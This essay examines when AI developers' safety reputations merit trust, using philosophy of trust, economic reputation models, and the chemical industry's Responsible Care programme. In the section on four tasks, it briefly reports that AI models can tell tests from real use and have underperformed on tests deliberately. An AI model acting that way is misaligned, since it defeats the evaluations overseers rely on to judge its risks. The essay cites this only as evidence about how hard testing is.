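# When an AI developer's safety reputation justifies trust, and when it misleads

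## What it means to trust an AI developer

Frontier AI developers, or AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write, program, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. They might also help someone make a weapon or break into a network, or act in ways their developers never intended. How likely such harm is depends a good deal on how carefully the company works. Customers, governments and the public see little of this work, so many of them rely on the company's safety reputation, which is what outsiders believe about how careful it is, based on its record, its own statements and what others say about it. Whether that is sensible depends on what exactly they are trusting the company to do and how hard that would be to check.

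A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and the others have to guard theirs.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will test its models and what it will do if the tests show danger. Most of the rules take an if-then form. For example, if a model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the company will tighten its security and restrict the model's use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments launched at a summit in 2023, counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. In the versions it compared, OpenAI promised to halt further development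 of any model in its "Critical" risk tier until safeguards met a set standard. Meta promised not to release a "High" risk model and to stop developing a "Critical" one.

These are voluntary commitments, public promises that no law requires a company to make. The European Union's AI Act and a California law, SB 53, now require some disclosure about safety practices, but Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary.

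### What outsiders cannot see

The developer knows what data went into a model, which safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests, while outsiders know only what the company chooses to publish. It may have good reasons to withhold information, such as protecting trade secrets or making the model harder to attack, but Bengio and colleagues point out that withholding it can also conceal bad practice. A sceptical university cannot simply repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020.

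The leading companies also have in-house models that are more capable than anything they sell. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies were worried about releasing such models. More than two dozen sources said that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. Readers cannot tell whether the sources are right, because the public has never used these models.

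Much else is hidden from outsiders for similar reasons. They cannot count the tests that a company ran but left out of its report. They cannot see the true state of its computer security, which the company could hardly publish in full even if it wanted to. When the company releases a model, they see the launch but not the earlier meeting where somebody may have argued unsuccessfully for another month of testing.

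### Reliance, trust and reputation

People mean several different things when they say they "trust" a company. In her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had relied only on his routine. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will. She describes it as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", and someone who trusts can be betrayed.

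Reliance and trust often occur together. Baier's example is a shopkeeper in a town where someone has been poisoning food on the shelves. His customers may rely on him to take precautions because he cares about his profits, and may also trust him to want them unharmed. A bank that buys access to an AI model is in a similar position. It can rely on the developer to guard the model's weights, since a thief who got them would have the developer's main product. The bank is also trusting the developer if it expects the developer to admit to a flaw that the bank would never have found itself.

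The political theorist Russell Hardin thought the right kind of self-interest could support trust more than Baier allowed. In a passage reproduced by the research project InterPARES Trust, he addresses the person he trusts: "You value the continuation of our relationship", and so you have your own reasons to take my interests into account. He called this encapsulated interest. A garage that wants a customer to return next year has this kind of reason to repair her brakes properly, and a developer has the same kind of reason to look after a large client's interests.

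This may not carry over to everyone else, since the victim of a fraudster who uses an AI model may have no relationship with the developer for the developer to want to continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* raises a second difficulty with the example of an employer who treats the women who work for him well, but only because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. He values the relationship and looks after most of their interests, but he ignores the one interest whose neglect they cannot detect, and they would not call him trustworthy if they knew. The same problem arises for anyone who relies on a developer's wish to keep its customers. That wish gives the company a reason to attend to whatever customers would notice, but they would not notice an unreported test.

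Baier's account also has problems. People trust strangers without assuming any particular good will in them, and it is not obvious that a company can have good will, though the philosopher Karen Jones was willing to say that firms have wills in a broad sense. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Katherine Hawley's alternative, which bases trust on commitments instead of motives. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch and you eat the leftovers. You rely on her, but she owes you nothing if she brings less one day. If the two of you had planned that day's lunch together, you could fairly expect an apology. Hawley's account seems to fit companies best. A developer that publishes a safety framework has made a commitment, whatever its motives, and someone who relied on the framework has grounds for complaint if the company ignores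 it.

A simpler definition of trust is enough for deciding what to do. To trust a developer is to rely on it to do a particular thing without checking that it does. Philosophers object, with some justification, that such definitions lose the difference between trust and reliance. Motive still matters under this definition, but as evidence that helps an outsider guess when the good behaviour will stop. Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his daily walks, had no way of guessing when the walks would stop.

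Trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness means actually being competent, honest and reliable at the thing in question, whatever anybody believes. Reputation is a matter of attitudes, and the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* that attitudes prove little. Fifty thousand buyers of a biscuit can be wrong, despite what advertisers suggest, and professional investors handed billions to the swindler Bernard Madoff. People can also distrust wrongly, as when parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and exposed their children to a worse risk. So when Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people really trust the AI industry, the finding is about attitudes and leaves open whether a given company protects its model weights well.

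O'Neill also gives a reason to expect reputation and trustworthiness to differ. Untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, since a false promise doesn't work if others can easily see through it. A careful company and one that is merely good at appearing careful may therefore look alike from outside, at least for a while. This makes raising the general level of trust a poor goal. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill told an audience at the British parliament that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim".

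### Four tasks

Placing trust intelligently means asking what you are trusting someone to do. Hardin treated trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you might trust a neighbour to water your plants while you are away but not trust him with your daughter. The two judgements are consistent, and the second need not be an insult to the neighbour. The question "Is this developer trustworthy?" is incomplete because it doesn't specify what the developer is being trusted to do.

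Outsiders mostly need an AI developer to do four things, which require different qualities. It should test its models carefully, report the results honestly, keep the weights secure, and hold back a dangerous model even when doing so hurts the company.

Careful testing depends largely on competence, so even a company with the best intentions can fail at it. Bengio and colleagues, for example, describe models that can tell a test from real use, and experiments in which models did worse on a test than they were able to. Reporting the results honestly takes little skill, but the company must be willing to accept the consequences of publishing bad ones.

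Keeping model weights secure also takes competence and steady spending. The developer has its own reason to protect the weights, because they are worth a great deal to it. But a company acting in its own interest will spend in proportion to what it would lose from a theft, and a theft might harm everyone else far more.

The fourth task conflicts with the developer's self-interest, because delaying a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. It also leaves the developer the most room for judgement. Baier observed that people who trust someone with a thing they value nearly always give that person some discretion in looking after it, but within limits. A babysitter who decides to repaint the nursery purple has overstepped, even if she meant it kindly. For AI developers the limits are vague. Safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk,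 unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power, so the company largely decides for itself whether its model has crossed the line that would require it to stop.

A developer can merit trust for one task and not for another. Suppose a company has an excellent security team but publishes only its flattering test results. It would be reasonable to trust the company to protect its model weights but not to believe its reports. Another company might test thoroughly and publish everything, including alarming results, then release the model anyway because a competitor is a month ahead. Readers could believe that company's reports, but they would be wrong to conclude that it would hold back a dangerous model.

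### When it is reasonable not to check

O'Neill remarks in a text on a University of Cambridge website that nobody needs to trust where there are guarantees or proofs. But proof takes money and time, and a simple calculation shows when it is not worth getting.

Let *q* be the chance that the developer does the task, *L* the loss if it does not, and *C* the cost of a reliable check, meaning one that always catches a failure in time to prevent the loss. Someone who does not check expects to lose (1 − *q*)*L* on average. Someone who checks pays *C*. Leaving the developer unchecked is reasonable when

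(1 − *q*)*L* < *C*, which is the same as *q* > 1 − *C*/*L*.

If a failure would lose $1,000 and a check costs $20, skipping the check is worthwhile only when *q* exceeds 1 − 20/1,000, or 0.98. When a developer does the task 95 times in 100, the expected loss without a check is $50, so the check is worth its cost even though the developer sounds dependable. At 99 times in 100, the expected loss is $10, and the check costs more than it could save on average.

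The threshold depends as much on the stakes and the cost of checking as on the company. If the loss rises to 100,000, *q* must exceed 0.9998. If the loss stays at 1,000 but a new check costs only 5, the threshold rises from 0.98 to 0.995. A developer that could reasonably go unchecked last year may therefore need checking this year, even if it hasn't changed.

At the other extreme, where a check costs as much as the loss, the formula gives a silly answer because any *q* above zero passes. The formula compares only checking and not checking. When no check is affordable, there is usually a third option, which is not to depend on the developer for that task. A customer can go without the model, and a government can forbid its release. It may also be possible to reduce *L*, as when parents who lend a teenager the car buy extra insurance without monitoring the driving.

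Real checks also miss some failures. If a check catches only half of them, it is worth buying at the original prices only when *q* is below 0.96. When *q* is 0.9, the buyer pays 20 to avoid an expected loss of 50 and still faces another 50. A check can therefore be well worth its price and still leave the buyer relying heavily on trust. Some of that trust shifts from the developer to whoever does the checking, which is the difficulty with audits.

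Checking may also change *q*. O'Neill notes that some systems of accountability distort the work they measure, such as an assessment regime for schools that damaged the education it was meant to assess. A developer that has to pass a fixed set of safety tests might likewise get better at those tests without becoming safer. Baier's worry that trust is a fragile plant, which may not survive an inspection of its roots, is less relevant here. It is a serious objection to checking between friends, but it seems minor with a company, since outsiders need the task to get done.

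Some losses cannot be reversed. For example, no one can recall model weights that a thief has copied. An average is a good guide for someone who will face the same choice many times and can absorb an occasional bad result, but a poor one when a single failure could be final. In that case it makes sense to demand a higher *q* than the formula gives, or to check even when the calculation comes out slightly against checking. The problem is worse because *L* is often little better than a guess.

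The formula also doesn't specify whose loss *L* is. A business deciding whether to look into a developer's testing will naturally count its own potential loss, perhaps the 1,000 of the example. Bengio and colleagues stress that many of the harms from AI fall on third parties, who are neither the developer nor its customer. If their losses bring the total to a million, the same check at the same price is worth buying unless *q* is above 0.99998. Trust in Baier's sense is accepted vulnerability, but when the business leaves the developer unchecked, third parties bear most of the risk without having accepted it. A government that decides on their behalf how much checking to require has to include their losses in *L*.

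## How a reputation can keep a company careful

Leaving a developer unchecked is reasonable only when *q*, the chance that it does the task anyway, is high enough. Economists have an argument that *q* can be high even for a company with no conscience, because customers pay more to a seller they trust, and a seller who cheats them loses that extra income once they notice. They were thinking of ordinary goods, such as clothes that may fade in the wash. The argument doesn't depend on courts, but it does depend on several other conditions, some of which are rare in the AI industry.

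### Profit as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, deliberately model a hard case in which no court enforces contracts and managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, but they talk to each other. If a firm sells one buyer a shoddy product, all of them know by the next period and stop buying from it.

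The threat of losing customers isn't enough to keep a firm honest when competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product. An honest firm then just breaks even, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. It could make a quick profit by passing off a cheap product as a good one, so it cheats. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for anything above the minimum quality, and the good product disappears from the market.

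A price above cost can solve this problem. An honest firm then earns a steady extra profit, which it forfeits if it cheats, so it keeps its promises as long as this future profit is worth more today than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler call the extra payment "protection money" and compare the firm's brand to collateral. The premium survives competition because informed buyers take a low price as a sign that the seller has too little to lose. Rivals instead compete by spending money on things that would be nearly worthless if their customers left, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. Machinery that is hard to resell serves the same purpose. A trained AI model is arguably this kind of collateral too, since a developer without customers could rent out its chips but would struggle to recover what it had spent on training.

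Shapiro calculated the premium in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), a working paper whose final version appeared in 1983. He treats a reputation as an asset that costs money to build, because a newcomer has to sell good products at the price of bad ones until buyers recognize their quality. The owner can later "milk" the asset by cutting quality, charging the old price until buyers notice, and then leaving the market. In his simplest case, the premium that prevents this equals the interest rate multiplied by the saving from cutting quality. If a good product costs $100 to make, the worst saleable one costs $60, and interest is 5% per period, the premium is 5% of $40, or $2.

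Buyers in that example always discover the true quality after one period. If they discover it only one time in ten, the necessary premium is ten times as large, and the product must sell for $120 instead of $102. Shapiro gives a safety feature as an example of something buyers may fail to detect even after purchase.

### When a shortcut pays

The same reasoning gives a simple condition for an AI developer. Suppose the company earns *r* each period that outsiders trust it. It can gain *g* immediately by cutting a corner, perhaps by skipping a month of testing. Outsiders find out with probability *p*, and then never trust the company again. One unit of profit in the next period is worth *δ* (delta) to the company today, where *δ* lies between 0 and 1. A low *δ* can mean either impatience or doubt that the company will survive.

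A company that loses outsiders' trust gives up *r* in the next period, which is worth *δr* today, then *δ*²*r* for the period after that, and so on:

*δr* + *δ*²*r* + *δ*³*r* + … = *δr*/(1 − *δ*).

Since it loses this sum only if someone finds out, its expected loss is *p* times as much. It therefore stays careful when

*g* ≤ *pδr*/(1 − *δ*).

The condition comes out the same if the company plans to cut the corner in every period until somebody notices.

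If *r* = 10 and *δ* = 0.9, the company's reputation is worth 90. If outsiders discover half of all shortcuts, the expected loss from taking one is 45, so the company refuses a shortcut worth 20. If they discover only one in ten, the expected loss is 9, and the company takes the same shortcut, even though its managers are no greedier than before. The company refuses this shortcut whenever the chance of discovery is above 20/90, or about 22%.

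Now suppose the company cares less about the future, with *δ* = 0.6, while outsiders still discover half of all shortcuts. The right side falls to 7.5, and the company takes the shortcut. Better detection would not help, because the whole reputation is now worth only 15, and the company would take a shortcut that gains it 20 even if it were certain to lose its reputation. A developer that expects to run out of money within a year may be in this position.

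### How long an opportunist behaves well

The company described so far cares only about profit. Outsiders hope that some companies are principled and would be careful even when carelessness would be more profitable, and they would like to identify these companies by their records. Two papers from 1982 explain why this is hard.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, study a monopolist with shops in many towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If one does, the monopolist can share the market or start a price war, which costs it more than sharing would. A few early price wars might scare off later rivals. The game theorist Reinhard Selten had noticed a flaw in this plan. In the last town there is nobody left to scare, so the monopolist will share, and the last rival will enter whatever happened earlier. A price war in the second-to-last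 town therefore achieves nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

In Kreps and Wilson's model, the rivals think it just possible that the monopolist enjoys price wars. An ordinary monopolist then does well to act as if it did, because sharing a market even once would reveal that it doesn't. Suppose the rivals put the chance that it enjoys price wars at 10%, and each would enter if it thought the chance of facing one was below 50%. An ordinary monopolist would then always fight any challenge until only four towns remained. With three left, a rival enters, and the ordinary monopolist fights with a probability of one in three. If the rivals initially put the chance at only one in a thousand, the bluff still deters them until about the last ten towns.

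The reputation here is for ruthlessness, but Kreps and Wilson also mention reputations for being "benevolent", and the same logic applies to a careful company. An opportunist will imitate a principled developer while it still has many chances to benefit from a good reputation. Suppose the game has a hundred rounds and an observer has seen ninety careful ones. Both kinds of company would have been careful in all ninety, so an observer who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the company was principled should still think so. The observer was right to rely on the company during those rounds, but they are little evidence of how it will behave in the last few, when an opportunist would stop pretending.

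*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) finds the same pattern when rivals have a slightly different doubt, namely that the firm may be following a fixed rule, such as always fighting. The firm will spend more on acquiring a reputation the more it values the future and the more future occasions it has to use that reputation.

Some firms do not bother to pretend. In one variant of Kreps and Wilson's game, a monopolist that cares very little about the future gives in at the first challenge. If an undisturbed town is worth twice the cost of a price war, this happens when *δ*, the weight the monopolist puts on the future, is below one third. Early good conduct is therefore some evidence that a company can be trusted, because it rules out companies too impatient or desperate to keep up an act, though not a patient opportunist.

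### Why a false reputation wears off

The rivals in these games see every move, but outsiders see much less of what an AI developer does. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) proves that, in the long run, this limited view can shorten the time an opportunist is able to pretend rather than prolong it.

Cripps and colleagues model a long-lived firm that serves one customer after another. The firm is either a kind that always behaves in a certain way or an ordinary firm that maximises its profit. Customers see only noisy signals of what it does. A diner with a stomach ache, for example, cannot be sure that the restaurant was to blame. Cripps and colleagues show that an ordinary firm cannot permanently keep a reputation for conduct that would not be in its interest in a single encounter. With probability one, customers eventually learn what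 kind of firm it is.

If customers could see everything the firm did, a single lapse would expose it, and fear of exposure could keep it honest indefinitely. When customers see only noisy signals, a lapse looks like bad luck. Once they are nearly certain that the firm is principled, one bad result hardly changes their minds, so the firm loses almost nothing by lapsing and does it again. Over the years, bad results become more frequent than a principled firm would produce, and customers realize that the firm isn't principled.

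The theorem doesn't specify when this happens, and customers who arrive earlier can do badly. It also assumes that careful and careless conduct produce signals different enough to tell apart with enough observations. When disasters are rare, collecting those observations could take longer than anyone can wait. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of a visible disaster each year and a careless one has a 5% chance. An observer who starts at even odds on which kind a company is should, after ten years without a disaster, put the chance that it is the careful kind at only about 60%.

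In this model, a firm's type is also fixed at the start, whereas real companies change owners and managers. Cripps and colleagues point to other models in which the firm's type can change. Reputations can last in those models because customers never become certain of the firm's type. An AI developer in that position must keep proving itself, which gives it a lasting reason to be careful. But after a change of leadership, part of its record reflects the decisions of people who have left.

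### Failures that nobody sees

Reputation can discipline an AI developer only if the developer's failures come to light and people can trace them to the company. Someone whose money or cooperation the developer needs must then punish it, and the developer must expect a future long enough for the punishment to hurt. These factors multiply together, so if one is close to zero, strength in the others helps very little.

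If a model writes broken code or goes offline, customers know within hours. But when a company skips a test for dangerous capabilities, usually nothing happens, and skipping it looks like good judgement. Suppose skipping the test adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, and nobody would otherwise learn that it was skipped. Then *p* is 0.001. With *r* = 10 and *δ* = 0.9, the right side of the condition is 0.09, so almost any saving is worth the risk to the company.

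The condition does not depend on the size of the catastrophe. The company can lose at most its own future, worth 90 here, whether the disaster costs other people a thousand or a million. If it costs them a million, a shortcut that saves the company 1 imposes an expected loss of 1,000 on everyone else, and the company still gains by taking it.

Reputations also form most easily when failures are frequent and people survive them. Diners learn which restaurants to avoid because bad meals are common and people complain about them. Outsiders learn about a developer from a one-time catastrophe only after the harm is done, and they may have no later chance to act on what they learned.

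The best reply is that *p* covers every way a shortcut might be discovered, not just a disaster. Outside researchers test released models, news of near misses leaks, and employees talk, as staff at Anthropic and OpenAI did when they told Axios they were worried about unreleased models. If one skipped test in four became public, the right side would be 22.5, enough to deter a shortcut worth 20. This seems a good answer for blatant omissions that many employees know about. It is weaker for a test that the company ran but designed so that it was unlikely to find anything, since even insiders might disagree about whether that was a shortcut.

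Failures can also be hard to trace to their source. Klein and Leffler assume that buyers know which firm made what they bought. When buyers can't tell, one firm's bad product hurts the whole industry, and each firm has less reason to take care. A bank knows whose model it is using, but someone who loses his savings to a fraudster's machine-written messages does not know which model wrote them. The police may not know either, particularly if the fraudster ran a stolen or downloaded copy. A developer that runs the model on its own computers may have records that would show whether its model wrote the messages, but it also has the most to lose by producing them. A very large disaster would presumably bring a serious investigation, so this problem is probably worst for small, numerous harms.

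### Harm to people who are not customers

Even when everyone knows who was at fault, the victims may not be customers who can take their business elsewhere. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) provides direct evidence on this from finance. It looks at firms that British regulators punished between 2001 and 2011. At the time, regulators disclosed nothing until an investigation was over, then announced the offence and the penalty together. The paper therefore measures how far a firm's share price fell, relative to what market movements would predict, over the three days around a single announcement. It subtracts the fine and any compensation from that fall and counts the rest as damage to reputation.

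Armour and colleagues found 40 clean cases. In 26 of them the firm had wronged its own customers or investors, for instance by selling them unsuitable products, and the average reputational loss was 2.31% of the firm's market value. In the other 14 the victims were third parties, as when a firm broke the rules against money laundering. In those cases the share price did 0.43% better on average than the penalties alone would imply, a difference they could not distinguish from zero. With only 14 cases, they could easily have missed a true loss of about 1%.

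Studies of pollution reach a similar conclusion, however. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that American companies lost market value when they broke environmental laws, but only by about as much as the legal penalties cost them. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed the result and found no significant reputational penalty on average in newer data either. Investors apparently did not expect customers to leave a company over pollution that harmed other people.

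None of these offences resembles a catastrophe, which would surely frighten a developer's customers as well as its victims. But the findings weaken the hope that the market will punish moderate harm to strangers. A VoxEU column on the British study concluded that regulators should impose much greater penalties when the victims are third parties. In the worked example, with one shortcut in ten discovered, a penalty worth 110 on top of the lost reputation would be just enough to deter a shortcut worth 20. Shapiro's model suggests that the law can also help by setting a minimum standard, which limits how much a firm can gain by exploiting its reputation. If a rule banned the worst shortcuts, and the most tempting one left was worth 8 instead of 20, fear for its reputation would deter the company even at that low rate of discovery.

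Defenders of reputation can also reply that an AI developer's most important relationships are with large clients rather than anonymous shoppers. These clients have lawyers and engineers, and they buy again every year. If a hospital builds a service on a model and the model harms patients, the hospital has to answer to them, so harm to people who never dealt with the developer becomes a dispute between the developer and a large client. This is an example of what Hardin calls encapsulated interest, and it probably protects patients quite well. It does not protect people harmed when someone else misuses the same model, and the hospital may never hear about them.

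A government may buy from a developer for decades, and, at least in a democracy, it answers to the people who would suffer from a disaster. Besides taking its business elsewhere, it can fine the company or forbid a release. It may be the closest thing to a customer who represents third parties. But a government may also want the most capable model as soon as possible, for its army or its economy, and then it will reward the developer for hurrying.

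Staff may be a stronger check than either. They see shortcuts that no customer could detect, skilled researchers are hard to replace, and they and their families would be among the victims of a catastrophe. Suppose a company's reputation is worth 90 in future profit, employees notice eight shortcuts in ten, and their resignations would cost the company a third of that profit. The expected loss from a shortcut is then 0.8 × 30 = 24, so the company refuses a shortcut worth 20 even if no outsider ever hears of it. Much depends on whether employees who notice a shortcut would leave. Some would have a financial stake in the company's success, and some would believe that a worse company would win if theirs slowed down.

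### A race with an end

The last requirement is a long future, which a race between developers can take away. Suppose the winner will take most of a market, a share worth 1,000, and skipping some tests raises one developer's chance of winning by five percentage points. That adds 50 to the gain from skipping them. The developer in the first example, which had 45 to lose, would now take the shortcut. A company that expects the losers to disappear also has little reason to value the years after a defeat, which lowers *δ*. If it wins, customers who no longer trust it may have nowhere else to go.

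A large prize can also make developers more careful. Klein and Leffler note that a firm with growing sales needs a smaller premium to stay honest, because it has more to lose later. In the worked example, with one shortcut in ten discovered, the right side rises from 9 to about 17 if *r* grows by 5% each period. A developer that expected to win a huge market by being trusted would have a great deal to lose if it were caught taking a shortcut. So the disagreement is about how companies win. A race makes developers more careful if buyers give most of their business to the developer they trust most, and less careful if buyers give it to whoever has the most capable model that month.

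A known closing date weakens a firm's incentive to be careful more than a short future does. Klein and Leffler show that if buyers and the firm both know when the firm will close, no premium can guarantee quality. The firm will cheat in the last period, so buyers won't pay extra then. With no future premium to lose, the firm will also cheat in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. If nobody knows the date, the premium can still work, although some buyers will be unlucky enough to deal with a firm in its final period.

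For an AI developer, the final round might be bankruptcy, a sale, or a model so powerful that the company expects never to need anyone's good opinion again. Outsiders can't predict when it will come, which helps keep the company careful until then. But the developer tests its models before anyone else sees them, so it would probably know first that the final round had come. That could also be when holding a model back matters most, and outsiders couldn't tell from an opportunist's long record of good behaviour what it was about to do.

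## What joining a voluntary safety programme tells outsiders: the chemical industry's Responsible Care

A company may have a clean record only because it has not yet had a reason to behave badly. Outsiders might learn more from the commitments a company signs, particularly if it joins a programme with written rules and other members to answer to. Several AI developers have signed joint commitments of this kind, but these are recent and their effects are hard to measure. The American chemical industry has run such a programme, Responsible Care, since 1989, and researchers have compared its members with companies that did not join.

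### Rules without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, Americans' favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% and unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%, according to polls cited in King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Except for people who lived within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless companies also harmed careful ones. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* calls this "spillover" harm.

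The chemical industry's main trade association, then named the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care in October 1989. Its roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, and each had to adopt the programme to stay in the association. They agreed to ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on matters from pollution and worker safety to relations with a plant's neighbours.

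The codes listed what companies should do without specifying the results they should achieve. Under the pollution code, for example, members promised an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't have to reduce them by any particular amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have kept this promise by using less paper in its offices. Members set their own targets. Once a year they graded their own progress and sent the association the result, signed by the chief executive.

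The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can go in punishing each other. Money was probably another reason. Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice* that a trade association depends on its members' dues, and members that feel too much pressure can leave, as some reportedly did.

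### Who joins, and what they do next

Economists expect two problems in a programme like this, both familiar from insurance. The first is adverse selection. People who suspect they are ill are the keenest to buy health insurance, and a programme that cannot turn anyone away may likewise attract the companies with the most to hide. The second is moral hazard, which arises after joining. A driver with generous insurance may take less care, and a company that membership protects from criticism may spend less on safety.

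Membership did offer something like insurance, because after an accident a member could tell a court or a newspaper that it had followed accepted practice. King and Lenox also describe the programme as a "smoke screen", because it made good and bad companies look more alike. Without the programme, each company would have responded to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could have learned something from the differences.

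Other scholars think a programme can work without formal penalties. The association held thousands of meetings a year, and a chief executive whose company lagged behind would have had to face colleagues who knew it. Managers might also accept new norms, such as a duty to people living next to a plant. And members could teach each other how to cut waste, which often saves money.

On this more hopeful view, dirty companies also have a good reason to join, because they have the most to learn. Their joining would not show that they are acting in bad faith or that the programme fails, but outsiders could no longer take membership as a sign that a company is clean. Evidence that the programme works has to come from what companies do after joining. Members should improve faster than non-members if shame, norms and shared know-how are enough, and more slowly if moral hazard is stronger.

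### What the emissions figures showed

Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected yearly figures on toxic releases from all but the smallest American factories. It publishes them in the Toxic Release Inventory, whether or not the factory's owner belongs to any programme. King and Lenox used the 1987 to 1996 figures for 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of these companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

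Some chemicals are far more poisonous than others, so King and Lenox weighted each one by the smallest spill that companies must report by law. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a facility with a given number of employees would normally emit, for each year and each narrow branch of the industry. A facility's score was the gap between this estimate and its actual emissions, and a company's score was the average for its facilities, weighted by size. A large maker of synthetic fibres therefore did not get a bad score just for being large or for making fibres.

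Companies that were dirty by this measure were more likely to be members. So were companies in dirtier branches of the industry, which fits the idea that members wanted insurance. But large companies, companies with well-known names and companies that made little besides chemicals also joined more often. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad name, so paying to improve it could be worthwhile for them even if others did nothing. The membership therefore seems to have included both companies with valuable reputations and dirty companies with poor records to hide.

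Outsiders could also infer little about a single company from its membership. King and Lenox report a correlation of only 0.079 between membership and a company's score, which implies that the average member scored a little over a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the average non-member. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member would be dirtier for its size and sector than a randomly chosen non-member about 58% of the time. Someone who assumed that the member was the dirtier of the two would therefore still be wrong about 42% of the time.

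After 1990, members improved their scores more slowly than comparable non-members. King and Lenox then repeated the analysis with fixed effects, comparing each company only with itself in other years to remove the influence of anything permanent about it, such as an awkward site. The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. However, only companies that joined or left during the period could contribute to this comparison, and few companies did either. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about the claim that membership made companies worse, but they are more confident that it did not make them better.

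King and Lenox also looked at total emissions, without adjusting for what was normal in each sector. The members' slower progress remained significant with fixed effects. Compared with the years before 1990, non-members' average yearly cut was about 11 percentage points larger, while members' was less than 2 points larger. The members may have relaxed, but King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have led campaigners and regulators to concentrate on the companies outside it. If so, the programme did some good through pressure on non-members rather than by improving its members.

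The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in these years, with reductions among non-members as well as members. A typical member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction since joining, and a reader could easily have made the mistake of crediting the programme for it.

King and Lenox raise two possible problems with their own results. Factories report their own emissions, so members may have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully. Members may also have produced more per worker, which would have made them look dirtier because the study measured size by number of employees. Both problems are serious for the finding about who joined. They matter less for the finding about improvement, because a company that reports everything every year still shows the correct percentage change. But if members were cleaner in 1990 than they looked, they may already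 have made the easy cuts in emissions, and their slower progress would not reflect badly on them.

### Looking for a fair comparison

The more serious problem is that companies chose whether to join. Suppose companies with old plants, which are expensive to clean up, joined in the hope of getting advice. They would have improved slowly with or without the programme, so a simple comparison with non-members would make the programme look less effective than it was. If companies joined because they were already planning to clean up, the programme would look more effective than it was.

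Membership was not assigned by lottery, which would have solved this problem. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, instead used an instrumental variable, which is something that pushes a company towards joining but has no other connection with pollution at the plant in question. Suppose that companies that get the push are 30 percentage points more likely to join, and that their plants pollute 3% more. If the push affects pollution only through membership, then membership must raise pollution by 3% divided by 0.3, or 10%.

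Dow Chemical is one of their examples. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less because it already does part of what the code requires. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, although the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution there. Another instrument was whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, when companies joined mainly for lobbying and other services.

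The final version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase equals about four years of reductions.

The exact figure is very uncertain. In an earlier version, with 2,735 plants, the main estimate was an increase of about 5% in air pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2% decrease to a 12% increase. Neither version shows a worthwhile reduction. Some of the dirtiest plants may have been exceptions, perhaps because they learned from other members. But in the earlier version, only about 1% of the observations of members' plants showed a reduction that could not easily be due to chance.

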